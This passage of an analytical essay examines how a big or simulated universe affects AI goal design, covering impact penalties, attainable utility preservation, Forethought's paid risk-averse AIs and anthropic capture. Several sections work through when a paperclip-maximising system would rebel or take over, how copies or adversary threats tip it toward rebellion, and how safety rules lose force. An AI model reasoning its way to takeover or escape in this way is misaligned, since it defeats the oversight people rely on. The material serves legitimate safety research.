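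The chance that you are simulated may depend on your own decision. In an example from Greene, a computer scientist, Margaret, has written a program that would simulate millions of versions of her past life. To save computing power, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. Running the program is worth 1 to her if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0.

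If Margaret runs the program, she gains strong evidence that the unsimulated Margaret runs it too, and therefore that she herself is one of the millions of simulated Margarets. So under evidential decision theory, she should not run it. Causal decision theory does not easily yield a stable answer, because running the program seems more likely to kill her the more confident she is that she will run it, and safer the more confident she is that she won't.

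Greene thinks humanity may be in a similar position. If civilizations refuse to simulate their ancestors for fear of ending their own worlds, there will be few such simulations, and we are probably not in one. But this conclusion depends on the simulators having the same fear. Greene also relies on the premise that we should not run an experiment unless the chance that it destroys us is exceedingly small. That premise is sensible for a particle collider, whose risks physicists can study, but much harder to apply to simulators about whom we know nothing.

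Having run many simulations is different from being about to run them. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a 2021 paper by the philosopher Teru Thomas, discovering that we were running billions of simulations could make it less likely that we are simulated, because most simulations probably don't contain simulations of their own. Margaret, for example, knows she is unsimulated once she has seen her results, because otherwise the program would have ended her world.

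### What acts inside a simulation are worth

The ratio holds only if a simulated kindness is worth as much as any other. If there is only a probability c that simulated people have experiences, the expected value of helping is 1 + cN. With ten million simulated copies, the project has the higher expected value if c is below about 10 per cent. But most people in the far future might be digital too. As Tomasik points out, anyone who doubts that simulated people matter also has reason to care less about that future, which lowers the value of the project.

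Views that give less value to duplicates also favour the project, because on those views ten million rescues of the same Ayumi might be worth little more than one. Tomasik rejects such views and adds that different civilizations would probably simulate her with small differences. Those differences would matter little on the saturation view, which discounts near-duplicates almost as heavily as exact ones.

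The assumption that the project is worthless inside a simulation matters even more. Suppose the project keeps a fraction b of its value there, perhaps because some simulations last a long time or because the simulators learn something from it. The project is then worth 1,000,000 × (1 + bN) across all the copies. With ten million simulated copies, it beats kindness if b is above about 0.0000009, so a one-in-a-million chance of full success in each simulation would be enough.

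Carlsmith notes that if we are simulated, our effects on the simulators' later choices become more important. Tomasik doubts that we could do much good this way. One simulation among thousands would add as little information as one reply to a survey of 5,000 people. We also don't know which acts would be informative, and the simulators might use what they learned for ends we oppose. If we can't tell whether our influence would do good or harm, b could be zero or negative. Long-lasting simulations don't clearly help either. A simulated civilization with a great future would probably run simulations of its own, and Carlsmith points out that we should then suspect we are in one of those.

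### Infinitely many copies of both kinds

In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many simulated copies of you and infinitely many unsimulated ones, so N is undefined until you choose a measure. Tomasik avoids the problem by considering only a huge but finite part of the universe. Bostrom suggests using density and centring the growing sphere on the computer that ultimately runs your simulation. That computer would be at the bottom level of reality, which nobody is simulating.

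This requires some idea of what the bottom level is like. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the simulation argument starts with a universe like the one we observe and covers only the simulations inside it, when it should also cover larger universes that might contain ours. He knows of no way to assign initial probabilities to our place in such a chain of universes, partly because the chain might be infinite.

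A measure that gives less weight to copies with longer descriptions could reverse this conclusion. Singling out one of ten million simulated copies takes about 23 extra binary digits, so all ten million together might weigh only about as much as one unsimulated copy. Helping Ayumi would then be worth about two kindnesses, and the project would be half a million times better. Tomasik replies that most people in the far future would also be hard to single out, so this measure would lower the project's value too.

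## AI systems whose goals or limits depend on their impact

An AI system that maximizes a written objective may need a theory of how large the universe is, because the objective may refer to everything that exists. A person who wants to help someone they know doesn't need such a theory.

Training shapes the behaviour of today's language models with examples and rewards. It doesn't produce a program that maximizes a written objective by calculating the value of every possible world and picking the best act. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) points out that no real system could do this exactly, because maximizing expected utility is generally too hard to compute. A big world therefore poses the clearest problems for idealized systems, and affects real ones only to the extent that they behave similarly.

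### Goals that are already met somewhere

In *Is the Default Outcome Doom?*, a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a very powerful AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of the observable universe, into paperclips. Suppose its designers try to make it safer by giving it a limited goal instead, such as making at least one million paperclips.

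A system whose goal is to make a million paperclips will keep making them after it reaches a million if nothing in its objective penalizes further work. A good reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly zero to having failed, since it may have miscounted or its memories may be false, so the system makes more paperclips to reduce that tiny probability.

Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't solve this. The system would make no extra ones, but it could inspect the existing ones again and again, and build ever more computers to search for mistakes. Bostrom rejects a target range of 999,000 to 1,001,000 for the same reason, since the system can never be completely sure that it is within the range.

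Now suppose that a careless designer writes "let at least one million paperclips exist", without saying where. In a big world, this goal is met before anyone turns the system on. It is tempting to infer that the system would do nothing, but that doesn't follow from Bostrom's argument. Let q be the probability the system gives to a big world, and let d be the amount by which some act would raise the chance of success in a small one. The act then raises the overall chance of success by

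(1 − q) × d

If the probability q that the universe contains copies of everything is 99 per cent, every act has a hundredth of the expected impact it would have in a small universe, but the ranking of acts is unchanged. A system with no other aims would therefore behave as if the universe were small. It would lose its reason to act only if q were exactly 100 per cent.

The factor 1 − q matters if the objective includes anything besides the chance of success. Suppose that running the factory raises the chance of success in a small world by 0.9 but lowers the rest of the objective by 0.02 on the same scale. A system that is sure the universe is small will run the factory. If q is 99 per cent, the expected gain is only 0.009, which is less than the loss of 0.02, so the system will leave the factory idle. New evidence about the curvature of space could raise q enough to make the system stop running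 the factory.

An idle factory does little harm, but the same factor can weaken a safety rule. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 100 that applies if no humans exist. In a big world there are humans elsewhere, so killing everyone on Earth would not trigger it. A system that was 99 per cent sure of a big world would therefore expect a penalty of 1 instead of 100 for killing everyone on Earth. The rule "let nobody be enslaved" has a similar flaw, because in a big world somebody is already enslaved, so enslaving someone here would not change whether the rule is broken.

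The designers obviously meant the people on this planet, and a capable system would probably know that. Bostrom answers that understanding what the designers meant doesn't give a system the goal of doing it. The designers would need to write the location into the goal, for instance by asking for a million paperclips from this factory. That would solve the problem of distant paperclips, but the system would still have a reason to keep checking its work.

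### Goals that add up the whole universe

If an AI's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the universe, an infinite universe makes every option equally good. This is the paralysis that Bostrom described for aggregative ethics. But a program that gives every option an infinite score may still choose one, and which one it chooses depends on how its programmers dealt with ties.

The result is even less predictable if some things count negatively, such as bent paperclips. The score is then infinity minus infinity, which standard computer arithmetic records as "not a number". Any test of whether one such score is greater than another returns false. A program that keeps its current best option until it finds a better one would therefore keep the first option it examined, whether that was shutting down or building a thousand factories.

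Programmers could try to change the objective so that it handles infinite totals. If they used Bostrom's extended decision rule, the system would be fanatical, meaning it would give up any finite number of paperclips for a slightly better chance of infinitely many. If they had it compare worlds only where they differ, it would rank its options sensibly and go back to turning the Earth into paperclips. A method that handles infinite totals well therefore makes a system with a bad goal more dangerous.

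### Penalties for changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest a way to make even a badly chosen goal fairly safe. A powerful system could "filter spam" by shutting down the internet, or "cure this person's cancer" by killing the patient. It would be very hard to list every harmful method in advance, so they propose to penalize large changes of any kind. The system maximizes

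U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ determines how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on u so that no amount of success can justify an enormous impact.

To measure impact, the system needs something to compare the world with. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which the system never turned on. They imagine sending the system's start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X is the event that the signal gets through, the impact is the difference between what to expect given X and given not-X.

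Even a minor act changes the position of some particles, and small changes can have large effects. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, a system serves apricots instead of biscuits to an unpredictable voter, who then decides a close election. They don't want to count this as a high impact, because nobody could have predicted it, so they compare probabilities instead of actual outcomes.

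Their main proposal is to describe the world with millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A system could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of these. If V is a complete set of readings, the penalty is

R = the largest value of |P(V given X) − P(V given not-X)|

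over all possible sets of readings.

Suppose the only measurement is whether the Shanghai index ends the year above a certain level. The chance of this is 60 per cent without the system, 59.99 per cent if the system filters spam carefully, and zero if it takes over the world. R is then 0.0001 for careful filtering and 0.6 for a takeover. Let u be 0.999 for careful filtering and 1 for a takeover, which would stop slightly more spam. If μ is 100, careful filtering scores 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989, and a takeover scores 1 − 60 = −59.

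Armstrong and Levinstein also consider other ways to measure impact. One is to check whether X makes much difference to any of a large set of utility functions, chosen to include the things people care about. Another is to ask how much evidence an observer 50 years later would need in order to tell whether the system had ever been on. A Londoner of the 19th century who left no trace at all presumably had a low impact. (As they write the formula for this measure, R increases as the system becomes harder to detect, so the penalty would have to use something like its inverse.)

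μ is difficult to choose. If it is too high, the system does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that as designers gradually lower it, the system might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They suggest exempting a particular good result from the penalty. For example, a system could recommend one of a thousand stocks, replacing a random choice. If its stock does best, they measure its impact against a world in which the random choice happened to be the best one. Getting rich then doesn't count as impact, but taking over the stock exchange still does.

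### Three definitions of impact in a big world

Armstrong and Levinstein don't apply their penalty to a big world, so the results below are inferences from their formula. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many planets like Earth, and an AI system takes over some of them. The table shows the penalty μR for the spam filter under three definitions of impact.

| What R measures | Penalty for careful filtering | Penalty for a takeover | Option with the higher score |
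|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI takeover happens anywhere | 0 | 0 | Takeover |
| The share of planets like Earth where one happens | 0 | 0 | Takeover |
| The Shanghai index on this planet | 0.01 | 60 | Careful filtering |

Under the first definition, a big world contains an AI takeover somewhere whatever the system does, so one more makes no difference. The system fails in this way only if it is very sure that the world is big. If it gives a big world probability q, and a small world would otherwise contain no takeover, the expected penalty for a takeover is 100 × (1 − q). The extra 0.001 of success outweighs this only if q is above 99.999 per cent. A system with more to gain from a takeover would need less confidence.

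The second definition fails even in a finite universe if it is large enough. With N planets like Earth, one takeover changes the share by 1/N, so the penalty is 100/N, which prevents the takeover only if N is below 100,000. Designers could multiply μ by N to compensate, but nobody knows N, and no finite μ would work in an infinite universe.

The third definition works as intended because events on other planets don't affect it. Armstrong and Levinstein's measurements are all of this kind, but a big world contains infinitely many cities that match any description of Dhaka, so the system needs a way to identify the right one. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the index could be defined as the output along a specific wire, which would pick out one exchange by its physical connection to the system. The test of whether an observer could detect the system is also local, since it considers only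 the region that the system can affect.

Comparing utility functions is riskier. If one function adds up all the happiness in an infinite universe, the difference between X and not-X is undefined. If another measures average happiness, the difference is zero even for the destruction of the Earth.

An unlimited penalty creates a further problem. Suppose R were the number of people a system affects. If every act, including doing nothing, had some chance of affecting infinitely many people, the expected penalty would be infinite for every option. Armstrong and Levinstein's main measure avoids this because it is a difference between probabilities, which can't be greater than 1.

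### Counting the effects of copies

A system might count its copies' effects as its own. Suppose it believes that N distant copies will do whatever it does, and measures impact against a world in which they all do nothing. If penalties add up across copies, and filtering spam incurs a penalty of 0.01 in each place, the total penalty is 0.01N. The benefit u can't exceed 1, so with more than 100 copies the system will never filter spam. With infinitely many copies, any act with a predictable local effect has an infinite penalty.

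If u were unlimited and added up across copies, the benefit would grow as fast as the penalty, and filtering would still be worthwhile. The system stops working because only the benefit has a limit. Armstrong and Levinstein included that limit to prevent large impacts.

The paper's own comparison mostly avoids this result, because it measures what would be different if this particular system had never turned on. The copies in other galaxies have their own wires and unstable gas, so they would filter spam either way, and their effects cancel out.

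But the cancellation isn't perfect. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability, under which a blocked signal can be evidence about other signals. Suppose the failure rate is the same everywhere and is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million. If this signal fails, the higher rate becomes almost certain. The expected failure rate among distant copies is then about 0.1 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent if the signal gets through. With a billion copies, the expected number of active systems differs by about 500,000, even though this system didn't cause any of them to turn on or off. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that designers could compare causal consequences instead, which would remove this effect.

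Ignoring every other system would be a mistake, though. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many low-impact systems on Earth might together have a large impact. In one of their examples, this combined impact is intended. An asteroid is approaching, and two systems, Alice and Bob, each calculate one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it. Each considers only the case where the other is off. The laser would then miss, so each can give the correct coordinate without expecting a large effect. Because both are in fact on, the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it.

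The same method could cause a disaster if the combined result were harmful. The penalty should therefore count only systems that can jointly change the same local measurements, which excludes those in distant galaxies.

### Preserving what a system could achieve

Attainable utility preservation, which the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures changes in a system's own abilities. Designers choose a set of extra goals that the system isn't trying to achieve. For each one, the system estimates how well it could achieve that goal after a given act, and how well it could do so after doing nothing. The penalty is proportional to

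|Q₁(act) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(act) − Q₂(nothing)| + …

where Q₁ is its estimate for the first goal, Q₂ for the second, and so on.

Suppose the extra goals are to produce steel, heat a building and send messages, and that the system's estimates for these goals after doing nothing are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. If it seized a power station, the estimates might rise to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, a total change of 2. Filtering one more message would hardly change the estimates. The method can therefore penalize a system for gaining power before it has used that power to change anything else.

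In a big world, the penalty works if the extra goals concern the system's own surroundings or what it will observe, because a distant copy's power station is of no use to this system. But if an extra goal were "let steel exist somewhere", the system would estimate that success was almost certain whatever it did, so that goal would add nothing to the penalty. These conclusions are inferences from the method.

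The penalty can also be too small for some kinds of damage, whatever the size of the universe. A system might poison a lake that has no bearing on any of its extra goals. Its abilities would stay the same, so the penalty would be small. Armstrong and Levinstein's method would catch this if it measured the condition of the lake.

### Systems that avoid risks

Forethought proposes making a dangerous gamble unattractive to an AI system. It gives the example of a system that has the unintended goal of making paperclips and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If the system values each additional unit of resources equally, it will cooperate only when people offer it more than half the universe. People can't give up that much, and the system might not believe the offer anyway.

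Forethought therefore suggests training systems to value extra resources less the more they have. Its preferred utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α determines how cautious it is. Economists say that this function has constant absolute risk aversion.

Let α be 0.01, and suppose the system thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they promise. If it rebels, it has a 50 per cent chance of a utility of almost 1, and otherwise gets nothing. It will cooperate for a payment of x dollars if

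0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This is true when x is more than 100 × ln 51, or about 393. An offer of $394 is therefore better than an even chance of the whole universe. If the system discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to payments of about ten cents a day.

The level of caution doesn't have to be exact. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the system is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but an offer of about $3.94 million would still stop it from rebelling. But too much caution is a problem, because a system might then prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to accepting a larger but less certain wage.

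### Whether the caution survives a large universe

Suppose the system cares about paperclips wherever they are, and a dollar buys one paperclip. With this utility function, a finite number of paperclips elsewhere doesn't change its choices. Forethought extends this result to cases where the number elsewhere is uncertain, as long as it is independent of the system's choice. The only other attitude to risk with this property is risk neutrality.

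With the bounded function x/(x + 1), by contrast, a large background removes the caution. Suppose cooperating gives the system a 51 per cent chance of 100 units, and rebelling gives it a 50 per cent chance of a trillion. If nothing else exists, cooperating is worth about 0.505 and rebelling 0.5, so the system cooperates. If a million units already exist elsewhere, cooperating adds about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and rebelling about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which makes rebelling about 10,000 times better.

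Forethought also considers a background that the system could control by taking over. If the system cooperates, the future number of paperclips depends on unpredictable human decisions. A takeover would remove that risk, but this gives a cautious system little extra reason to rebel. If a successful takeover would yield 1,000 paperclips, the necessary payment rises from about 392.95 paperclips to at most 393.18, however unpredictable the future is.

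If the background contains infinitely many paperclips, the formula gives the system no reason to cooperate unless its designers add a rule, such as comparing gains as a finite background grows. It is simpler to apply the formula only to resources the system controls, which also fits Forethought's definition of wealth. But it may be hard to ensure that a system's ultimate aims are limited in the same way.

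### Cautious systems with copies

Forethought argues that copies don't undermine this kind of caution. If a system prefers cooperating to rebelling in one case, it also prefers that all its copies cooperate, as long as their results are independent. With n copies that value one another's resources as their own, the expected utility of rebelling is almost 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Accepting an offer of $394 each gives 1 − 0.49992ⁿ, which is slightly higher for any finite n.

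Forethought's argument doesn't cover results that depend on one another, and its formula can give the opposite answer when they do. Suppose all the copies' payments depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether people like us keep promises to machines, so that there is a 51 per cent chance that all the copies are paid and a 49 per cent chance that none are. The expected utility of cooperating then can't be more than 0.51, however large the payments. If the rebellions succeed or fail independently, two copies that both rebel have an expected utility of about 0.75, so no payment would be enough to stop them.

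If instead all the rebellions depend on the same unknown weakness in human defences and the payments are independent, more copies make cooperation more attractive. If both sets of results are completely linked, the comparison is 0.51 to 0.5, as it was for a single system. Designers therefore need to know which results are more closely linked. They also need to consider whether copies share a plan or treat their own choices as evidence about one another's.

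If a system has infinitely many copies, Wilkinson's theorem implies that it should be risk-neutral, provided it accepts evidential decision theory, values distant resources impartially and compares worlds over growing regions. Such a system should rebel, even though it would cooperate if it had any finite number of copies with independent results. This conclusion doesn't apply to a system that cares only about its own pay.

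An AI system costs its developers more to employ if it cares only about its own pay, because each copy running on Earth then needs its own payment. If the copies value one another's pay, paying one of them ten cents a day is enough. Forethought recommends paying every copy, since the wages would be a small fraction of what their work is worth.

### Objections to risk-averse systems

Payments won't deter a system powerful enough to be nearly certain that it could take over. If it thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of taking over and a 90 per cent chance of being paid, it will rebel, however large the payment. Forethought accepts this, but expects that weaker systems will come first and could help people make the stronger ones safe.

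It is also uncertain whether training will produce the right attitude in the cases that matter, since nobody can safely train a system on real opportunities to take over the world. The experimental evidence is limited but somewhat encouraging. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which training on 32 examples was enough to make the language model GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. It also reports 2026 experiments by Kristina Zhang and colleagues in which, across several training methods, caution learned from low-stakes gambles carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes.

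These results concern choices between gambles. Forethought cites no experiment on what language models do when they believe their goal is already met elsewhere or that they have copies in distant galaxies, and such an experiment may not exist.

A more serious objection to the utility function itself is that it leaves a system vulnerable to threats. The function limits how good an outcome can be, but not how bad. Suppose a system values blue paperclips, and each red one cancels a blue one. With α at 0.01, a world with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of 1 − e²⁰, or about −485 million. Forethought notes that this system would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome.

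An adversary could control the system by threatening to make red paperclips unless the system helped them seize power. If helping reduced the chance of 2,000 red paperclips by even one in 400 million, that would be worth more to the system than any payment it could receive in a world without red paperclips.

The best reply is that pay is also valuable if the adversary carries out the threat. The system could use $394 to make blue paperclips, which would reduce the loss from 485 million to about 9 million, so it has a strong reason to avoid getting red paperclips without pay. Suppose that if the system refuses to help, there is a 20 per cent chance that the adversary makes red paperclips and a 90 per cent chance that the developers pay the system, and that if it helps, both chances are 10 per cent. The chance of red paperclips without pay is then 2 per cent if it refuses and 9 per cent if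 it helps, so it should refuse.

This works only if the money can still buy something. An adversary might threaten to send the red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth. The system could no longer use its pay to reduce the damage, so it would compare 20 per cent with 10 per cent and help the adversary. Developers could promise extra pay for reporting threats, but that wouldn't help either. They could also make threats of their own, which would be hard to justify.

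Even without an adversary, the system depends on its developers, who might go bankrupt or break their promises. It might prefer the risk of a single escape attempt to years of uncertainty. One answer is that such a system cares mainly about its next few hundred dollars. At $10 a day, it would receive $394 in about 40 days, so most later dangers would hardly matter to it. At ten cents a day, this would take almost 11 years, which makes the answer much weaker. That is a good reason to pay the system far more than the minimum, which Forethought recommends for other reasons.

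### Systems that may be in a simulation

An AI system may also be cautious because it suspects that it is in a simulation. EA Forum's *Anthropic capture*, which takes its title from a term in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes this as a way to control the system. The system would try to behave in ways that its simulators would reward. If it thought they might be testing its obedience, it could have a reason to cooperate even if nobody on Earth could stop it.

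Suppose a system believes it would succeed in a takeover with probability p if its world is real, and would get nothing from a rebellion in a simulation. If it cooperates, it will receive its pay with probability c in either case. If s is the probability that it is in a simulation, and the pay is large enough to give it a utility of almost 1, a system with Forethought's utility function will cooperate when

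c > (1 − s) × p

If p is 90 per cent and c is 51 per cent, an offer of payment alone isn't enough to make the system cooperate. But it will cooperate if it thinks there is more than about a 43 per cent chance that it is in a simulation.

A risk-neutral system is much harder to control this way. If cooperation pays $1,000 and a successful takeover is worth $10²⁰, it will cooperate only if it thinks the probability that its world is real is less than about 6 in 10¹⁸. Anthropic capture therefore works far better with a system that is easily satisfied. These calculations are inferences from the two proposals, not published results.

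The argument also assumes that the system values rewards inside a simulation. If it cares only about paperclips in the simulators' world, those rewards are worthless to it. Both options then matter only if its world is real, so it should compare p with c and rebel. Whether Neal's simulated chooser had a reason to take one box depended on the same assumption.

Nobody knows what the simulators would reward. In an infinite universe, some may reward obedience and others rebellion, and how common each kind is depends on the measure used to weigh them.

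In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom argues that powerful beings probably exist, perhaps as the simulators of our world or elsewhere in an infinite or immense universe. An AI system that took this seriously might start to serve what it imagined these beings wanted instead of what its builders wanted. This anthropic capture would make the system more dangerous if it concluded that the beings favoured a takeover.

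Developers can get some of the same benefit from ordinary tests. Forethought expects AI systems in training to recognize that an apparent chance to take over might be a test, and that monitors might be watching. Developers can make this suspicion reasonable by running many realistic tests, and they can decide for themselves which behaviour to reward.
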